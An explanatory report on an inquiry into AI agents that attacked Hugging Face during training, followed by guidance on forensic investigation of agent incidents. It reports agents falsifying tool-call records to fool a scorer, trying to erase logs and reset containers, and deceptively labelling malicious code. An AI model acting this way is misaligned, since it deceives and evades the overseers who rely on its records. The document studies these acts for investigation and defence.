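To check how complete the final set of transcripts was, the researchers randomly sampled 100 messages sent between 7 and 13 July, excluding files. They had an AI model search the transcripts for the action that wrote each message. It found the exact action for 93. Six more probably came from agents in the set, and the last remained untraced.

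METR concludes from this that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. Finding 93 in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%. The sample also came only from messages still on the board, so it couldn't reveal deleted messages or agents that had attacked without posting.

Some of the gaps came from resetting an agent's container, the isolated environment it works in, to an earlier state. This erased the latest part of the agent's transcript and its memory of that period. In the test, two of the messages came from an agent that had lost part of its record this way. It later saw messages it had written and reasoned that it didn't remember sending them. If an investigator had asked whether it wrote them, it could have sincerely said no.

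The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, giving only approximate start and end times. The researchers looked for places where an agent had happened to learn the real time, such as by checking the computer's clock, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw the time $t_a$ at step $a$ and $t_b$ at step $b$, the estimate for a step $k$ between them is

$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}(t_b - t_a).$$

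For example, if an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:10 at step 240, the estimate for step 210 is 14:02:30. The formula assumes that every step takes equally long, so one slow command can make the estimate wrong.

To check their method, the researchers hid known times one by one and estimated each from the others. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. These tests favour stretches where an agent saw the time often, so the researchers also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Their times were accurate to within seconds for the ten actions where an agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten where they had estimated it.

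That is accurate enough to reconstruct how an attack developed over several days, but often not to show which of two agents acted first. Taking times from a transcript is also risky because an agent may have falsified it. The researchers' software reduced this risk by rejecting times that didn't fit the order of events or fell outside the transcript's start and end.

### The falsified tool calls

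At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls. In some, the transcript showed one command when a different one had run. In others, the agent had added false text to a command's real output. Investigators therefore can't assume, when attributing blame, that even a genuine transcript correctly records which commands an agent ran. An agent can also alter its record as it works, without waiting to edit a saved file.

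All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed a particular word returned a different one, and the agent commented in its reasoning that the test had worked. The agents shared the method on the message board, and others repeated it. METR found no case of an agent falsifying many calls to reach a further goal.

The agents' stated aim was to fool ExploitGym's automated scorer. They had worked out how to calculate the flags without completing their tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. In fact, OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

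At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in changing their transcripts. In the cases METR saw where agents explained why, they mentioned the scorer and never human readers. Reasoning written while an agent acts is better evidence of its aims than an explanation it gives afterwards, although either may be incomplete. The agents apparently didn't try to falsify their reasoning, which often discussed their plans openly.

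The agents did sometimes mislead people outside OpenAI. One submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it a temporary diagnostic test. So an absence of plans to deceive human readers of the transcripts doesn't mean the agents were generally honest with humans.

Many agents also aimed to remove material already in their transcripts. Some edited or deleted logs they could reach, but the researchers received transcripts from a different logging system. Others aimed to cause a container reset that would erase recent entries. METR found no evidence that any agent had succeeded by 13 July, although it might have missed a successful attempt.

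### OpenAI's account of the altered records

OpenAI also reports that the models tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the scope of the inquiry.

OpenAI's claim is plausible for the graders, because the ExploitGym scorer didn't read transcripts, but harder to accept for the monitors. They may have read the same transcripts that the researchers received, at least 96 of which contained false entries. The claim could still be true if the monitors use a separate record of what ran, or if OpenAI meant only attempts to rewrite earlier entries, which METR agrees seem to have failed. Because it is unclear which logs OpenAI meant, critics who call the statement disproved go too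 far. Still, someone reading the statement would have no reason to suspect that a transcript might show a command that never ran.

The two reports also differ over what led to the attack. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks most of them mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% were mainly motivated by the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR didn't check these classifications in detail and says the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's shorter account acknowledges that many agents kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer, which is closer to METR's view.

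Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the technical report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. The complaint is fair because readers need such quotations to judge OpenAI's claims about motives. The shorter account does include some quotations.

### AI analysts from the same family as the suspects

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the researchers gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked samples by hand, but METR says they often had to defer to these agents.

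The analysts made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also missed some falsified tool calls, including those of the agent that had started the message board. The true number of altered transcripts is therefore probably somewhat higher than 96.

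Bias is harder to correct. The analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. When one described the malicious code submitted to Hugging Face, it didn't make clear that the agent had been deceptive. The researchers asked another analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the submission.

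GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but says it can't rule out having missed a lie. The finding that the agents rarely tried to deceive people is the most vulnerable to this problem, because it depends on the analysts recognising deception. The count of falsified calls is less vulnerable, since a lenient analyst would tend to undercount them.

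METR believes that a capable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But no team of three could have read this much text in six days. An easier safeguard would be to have another company's model repeat the most important searches, as Dai and colleagues did when they classified agent frameworks. Both models could still make the same mistake, but the second would be less likely to favour the first company's agents.

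### Whether anyone can verify the records now

Critics of the inquiry have argued that nobody can now prove the transcripts complete and accurate, and strictly speaking they are right. OpenAI assured the researchers that it had removed nothing from them, and the researchers noticed no sign that it had. But METR doesn't describe any hash or signature made at the time that would let an outsider check. A recorder outside the agents' reach that signed each command as it ran could have settled many of these doubts.

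The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran Artifactory. They could probably have edited or deleted messages by then, and the researchers had no transcripts from those last days. METR thinks significant changes are unlikely, because every attempt to delete messages that it had seen failed and the agents had little reason to delete them.

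METR gives a better argument for trusting most of the transcripts. The falsifications it found were crude, and if agents had developed a method that removed every trace of itself, METR would expect to see some attempts of intermediate quality. The agents also tended to announce their discoveries on the board, and a way to clean up a transcript would have been useful to hundreds of them. METR saw no announcement of such a method, though it acknowledges that it didn't search for one thoroughly.

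The number of separate records also makes a large deception harder. To hide its part in the attack, an agent would have had to falsify its transcript and keep its reasoning consistent with the false version. It would also have had to account for other agents' messages that mentioned it and for whatever Hugging Face had logged. The agents' method could change only what the transcript showed for a tool call, and the transcript still showed the steps they took to set it up.

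This argument is weaker for an action inside an agent's own container, where the transcript may be the only record. If one of the 96 altered transcripts shows a harmless command at an important moment, investigators may be unable to confirm that the command ran. They have a better chance with commands sent to Hugging Face. METR relied on Hugging Face's published timeline for some technical details, so a useful next test would be to compare the transcripts with Hugging Face's original logs.

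## How an investigator can weigh rival accounts

METR's team had to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack partly from records that the suspects had altered. A company investigating an ordinary outage can avoid some of that trouble by copying its records before anyone has much time to change them.

### Preserving the evidence

Digital forensics means collecting and analysing computer data for use as evidence. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), published by the US standards agency, divides the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. It prioritises sources for collection by how useful each is likely to be, how soon it may disappear and how much effort it takes to get.

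The investigator copies each source, checks that the copy's hash matches the original's, and works only on the copy. A custody log lists everyone who has held the evidence, what they did with it and when. Kent and colleagues advise preserving the evidence even if nobody knows yet whether the case will lead to disciplinary or legal action.

Matching hashes show only that the copy matched the original at the time of copying. If the investigator copies session 7's transcript at nine in the morning, the engineer has had almost seven hours to edit it. The custody log should therefore also list who could have changed the file before it was copied.

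Disconnecting the workstation from the network would stop the second administrator from changing it remotely. Switching it off would also do this, but would lose whatever was in memory, such as a list of running programs. Kent and colleagues also warn that turning on extra logging after an incident can alter the evidence and alert an attacker.

ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), usually called ISO/IEC 27037, covers the same early steps internationally but explicitly leaves out analysis. It is still current, although BSI, the British standards body, lists it as under review. ISO's newer *Forensic sciences — Part 4* (2025) covers how experts in every forensic discipline should interpret what they observe.

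### What agents add to the evidence

With an agent, the investigator also needs the prompts, the documents and tool results the agent read, the exact model version and settings, and the model provider's records of each request. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks this evidence by how quickly it disappears. The full text sent to the model is near the top because it usually vanishes after the request unless somebody logged it. The model's weights and training data last much longer, but normally only the provider has them.

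There is no standard procedure for getting evidence from a provider, so on the first day the company should ask the provider to preserve its records. It should also ask which model version answered the requests, because the provider can update or retire a model before anyone examines it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated link between an agent's behaviour and the model, settings and retrieved documents behind it. Without that link, an outsider usually can't confirm that the model under test is the one that acted.

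In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) compared disk images from before and after each action to study what the open-source agent OpenClaw leaves on a computer. OpenClaw's transcript gives every tool call an identifier, which also appears in a separate runtime log. If a call is in the log but missing from the transcript, that suggests somebody edited the transcript.

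OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old when it starts up, so an engineer who restarts the agent two days after an incident to ask what happened could destroy that log. A deleted transcript is easier to recover because OpenClaw only renames the file. OpenClaw doesn't save the full text sent to the model, so an investigator has to reconstruct it from configuration and memory files that may have changed since.

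Investigators also need to preserve the links between records. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave AI readers the logs of agents working in a simulated bank and asked which earlier record an agent had cited for a value, such as an account number. The agents cited records by short labels, and in one condition the researchers withheld the table matching labels to records. In 28 cases the question couldn't be answered without that table, but one reader, Claude Sonnet, named a source in 26 of them, correctly in 22.

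Those 22 answers were guesses, but they would look like good forensic work if scored only on correctness. An investigator who uses an AI reader should require it to cite the entry that supports each finding, and should accept "the records don't show this" as an answer.

### Aligning clocks and building a timeline

The investigator next puts entries from different records in order. Suppose the workstation logged a file upload at 01:55:08, and the storage service logged the same upload at 01:58:10. The workstation's clock was then 3 minutes and 2 seconds behind the storage service's, so a deletion call the workstation logged at 02:11 belongs at about 02:14. A second event that both systems logged after the deletion would show whether the gap had stayed the same. METR used similar reference points to estimate when agents acted.

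The timeline should keep each original time beside the corrected one, in case the correction is wrong. It should also give each entry's source and the people who could have altered the entry, because the investigator will need both to weigh the evidence.

### The limits of rerunning an agent

Engineers can often confirm a fault in ordinary software by repeating the steps that led to it, but this works less well with agents. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failures by teams of agents doing web tasks, then reran each task three times. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. Even so, a rerun reproduced the original failure 68% of the time, and all three reruns reproduced it for only 41% of the failures.

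A replayed run can differ from the original partly because a provider's servers process several customers' requests together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change how the hardware does its arithmetic, which slightly changes the scores the model gives to possible next words. If two words score almost equally, the model may choose a different one in the replay, and the rest of the run may then go differently. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed random seed, replays exactly.

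Suppose session 7 did delete the volume, and that a rerun would repeat such an act about 68% of the time, as in Luan and colleagues' tests. About one rerun in three would then show no deletion, so a harmless rerun does little to clear the agent. A rerun that does delete the volume shows only that the agent might have done it in session 7.

Reruns are more useful for studying what led to an action. Luan and colleagues also replayed the recorded messages and tool results up to a chosen point and let the agents continue from there, which raised the reproduction rate to 81%. An investigator could restore a copy of session 7 just before the deletion, using a dummy volume, and run it 20 times with a suspicious web page in its history and 20 times without. If the agent deleted the volume in 14 runs with the page and one run without it, the page probably mattered. But the experiment could give the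 same result if somebody had added the page to the transcript afterwards, so the investigator must first establish that the agent read it in the original session.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that claims about which part of an agent's history caused an action should be tested by changing that part and rerunning the agent. They also found that consistent results across reruns can mislead. They saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored five copies of each, with a fixed script in place of a model and tools that sometimes failed at random. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time.

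Pakhomov and Nijkamp's saved files had identical hashes but left out the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that position too, every copy matched the original. An investigator should therefore compare a restored session with the original run as well as with other copies. The session may still differ from the original for harmless reasons. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), 70 of 94 recorded coding runs replayed exactly, and the mismatches in the rest came from commands that print unpredictable values, such as random tokens.

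### Likelihood ratios

Kent and colleagues advise investigators to try to prove or disprove each plausible explanation, and to accept that sometimes no conclusion is possible yet. They don't explain how to combine several pieces of inconclusive evidence. ISO's 2025 standard includes a method for doing this, the likelihood ratio. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* reports that the vast majority of experts in forensic statistics support this method.

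Let $A$ be the explanation that the agent issued the deletion, $F$ the explanation that a person did it and planted a matching tool call in the transcript, and $E$ a piece of evidence. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(A \mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid A)}.$$

The left side is the odds of framing after seeing the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a person framed the agent than if the agent did it. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't favor either account.

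### The 02:14 incident in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the transcript contains the deletion, and the investigator starts out thinking there is a 90% chance that the agent issued it and a 10% chance that the agent was framed. The odds of framing are then 1 to 9.

| Evidence | Probability if the agent did it | Probability if a person framed it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of framing afterwards |
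|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript contains the deletion | Same | Same | 1 | 10% |
| The provider's record has no matching model output | 2% | 90% | 45 | 83% |
| The request came from a staff laptop | 5% | 50% | 10 | 98% |

The transcript entry doesn't help an investigator decide whether the agent made the call or a person framed it, even though it looks like the most direct evidence. The entry would be there if the agent had made the call, and a person framing the agent would make sure it was there too.

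The investigator then asks the model provider for its record of the session and finds no output containing the command. That would be rare if the agent had issued the command, though the provider might have lost the record or filed it under another account. If somebody had typed the tool call into the transcript, the chance of finding no such output would be 90%, which allows for a careful forger who first got the model to write out the same command as an example. The finding is 45 times as likely if the call was forged, so the odds of forgery become $\frac{1}{9} \times 45 = 5$, or 5 to 1, a probability of 83%.

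Finally, suppose the storage service's log shows that the request came from a staff laptop, not the workstation where the agent was running. The agent could have reached the laptop over the network, but this is unlikely, whereas a person might have used either machine. The odds that a person made the request rise to 50 to 1, or about 98%.

This result is only about who issued the command. It doesn't show whether the engineer or the second administrator used the laptop, and a laptop's address, like the home address that helped identify Sharp, doesn't reveal who was typing. The calculation also assumes that $A$ and $F$ are the only possibilities. If there is a third, the investigator has to add it and estimate the probability of the evidence under it.

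### Where the numbers come from

The answer depends on the starting odds. If the investigator had given framing only a 1% chance at first, the same evidence would raise it to 82%. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* gives a more extreme example, in which evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million leaves a proposition only 9% probable because its starting odds were one to ten million. An investigator can therefore report the likelihood ratios and let the employer or court set the starting odds.

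Lund and Iyer object that the theory behind likelihood ratios applies to a person's own decisions, so somebody else cannot simply adopt an expert's ratio. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues dispute this in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2018). The objection is stronger when the expert's figures are guesses, as they would mostly be in a case like this one.

Past uses of the method in digital forensics have had this problem. *Quantitative evaluation of the results of digital forensic investigations* (Overill and Collie, 2021) reports that one analysis of 20 internet auction frauds in Hong Kong produced a likelihood ratio of 164,000 in favour of the prosecution. The underlying probabilities came from a survey of the customs investigators who had worked on the prosecutions, so the ratio may reflect their confidence more than how often such evidence misleads.

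A company could measure some of the figures. It could check the 2%, for example, by taking 500 tool calls that its agents are known to have made and counting how many have no matching output in the provider's records. Estimating how often a forger would leave a given trace is much harder. If changing a guess from 90% to 60% would change the conclusion, the investigator should say so in the report. Here it wouldn't, because the probability of framing would still be about 97%.

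### Counting separate hands

The calculation multiplied the two likelihood ratios, which is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once we assume who did it. Overill and Collie write that items of digital evidence are often independent to a first approximation. But two items are not independent if the same person could have falsified both.

Suppose the investigator never contacted the provider and used the company's copy of the provider's records. The second administrator manages the storage that holds both this copy and the company's copy of the storage service's log. Perhaps the agent did delete the volume, and the administrator altered both copies to make the engineer look like a forger.

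Let $t$ be the chance that the administrator did this, whichever explanation is true. The probability of seeing both pieces of evidence if the agent did it is then

$$t + (1-t)(0.02 \times 0.05),$$

and if a person framed it, $t + (1-t)(0.90 \times 0.50)$. With $t$ at 5%, these come to about 5.1% and 47.8%. The combined likelihood ratio falls from 450 to about 9, and the probability of framing falls from 98% to 51%.

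The next table compares this with two records whose keepers don't cooperate, each of whom has the same chance of having falsified their own.

| Chance of falsification | Two separate keepers | One administrator over both |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 98% |
| 1% | 97% | 82% |
| 5% | 89% | 51% |

If there is even a 1% chance that one person altered both records, together they are only about as strong as evidence as the provider's record alone. The possibility of tampering weakens the evidence much less when different people keep the records, because both would have to falsify them in ways that happened to agree.

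An investigator should count how many independently controlled sources the records come from, not how many logs there are. OpenClaw's transcript and its runtime log are two files, but anyone with the engineer's access to the workstation can edit both, so in a dispute with the engineer they count as one source. Kent and colleagues recommend forwarding logs to a central server to stop unauthorised users from tampering with them. That helps protect the logs from the engineer, but if the second administrator runs the server, storing more logs there adds no protection against that administrator. The easiest improvement would be to get both records again directly from the model provider and the storage service.

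### Telling the explanations apart

Framing is one of several explanations an investigator may have to consider. The table lists evidence that would help tell five of them apart. Preferably, this evidence should come from records that none of the suspects could alter.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own error | The provider's record contains the command, and the agent had just misread a result or made a wrong assumption | A person or an untrusted document had asked for that deletion |
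| A human instruction | The provider's copy of the conversation contains a request to delete the volume, even if the local transcript doesn't | The provider's copy is complete and contains no such request |
| A planted input | The agent read a page or file containing the instruction before the deletion, and reruns without it delete the volume less often | The text appeared only afterwards, or the agent never opened it |
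| A borrowed credential | The storage service logged the request, but the provider has no matching output, and another program or machine sent it | The operating system's log shows that the harness started the command |
| A forged transcript | The transcript and the provider's record contain different commands or instructions, or an earlier hash doesn't match | The provider's record and the operating system's log both agree with the transcript |

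More than one row of the table can be true of the same incident. The frame-up in the worked example combines a borrowed credential with a forged transcript, and an engineer who ordered a deletion might later remove that order from the record.

The first two rows also overlap. Gruber and Hilgert sort actions into those a user directly requested, those the agent derived from an ambiguous request, those it started on its own, and those nobody can classify. If the engineer told session 7 to delete unused volumes and it deleted the production volume, the action belongs in the second group, because the agent was following a human instruction but misjudged which volumes were unused.

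A planted input can also be code, as in the tests by Yang, Lu and colleagues, so the investigator may need a record of what each script did as well as the command that started it.

### Blameless review

Many engineering teams follow a serious outage with a blameless review. The participants assume that everyone acted sensibly given what they knew, and look for the conditions that let an ordinary mistake do so much damage. After the 02:14 incident, they might ask why a token for routine work could delete a production volume, and why the storage service didn't delay the deletion. Teams hope that people who don't expect punishment will describe their mistakes accurately.

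Discussing errors without punishing them could also make false accusations against agents less common, because an engineer who expects to be dismissed for a typing error has much more reason to say that the agent did it than one who expects only a discussion. A team should be as wary of stopping at "the agent did it" as at "human error", since neither explains why the deletion was possible.

A blameless review can hide a deliberate act. Participants who assume good faith are unlikely to ask whether a colleague forged the transcript, and a dishonest colleague taking part would learn what evidence the others had. Sharp was on the team repairing the damage he had caused, and a friendly discussion of access controls would have helped him avoid suspicion.

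The objection is a good reason to limit the promise, but not to abandon it. The US Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own violations to a confidential system run by NASA, unless the violation was deliberate or criminal. A company could likewise promise not to punish honest mistakes, while excluding sabotage and falsifying records.

If someone outside the affected team copies the logs and requests the provider's records before the review, a dishonest participant has less opportunity to change them. The review can then begin with an agreed timeline, including who issued each command, which a team can establish without blaming anyone. If the records conflict in a way that lost data or a wrong clock can't explain, such as a logged tool call that the model never wrote, the team should pause the review and pass the question to an investigator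 who doesn't work with the suspects.
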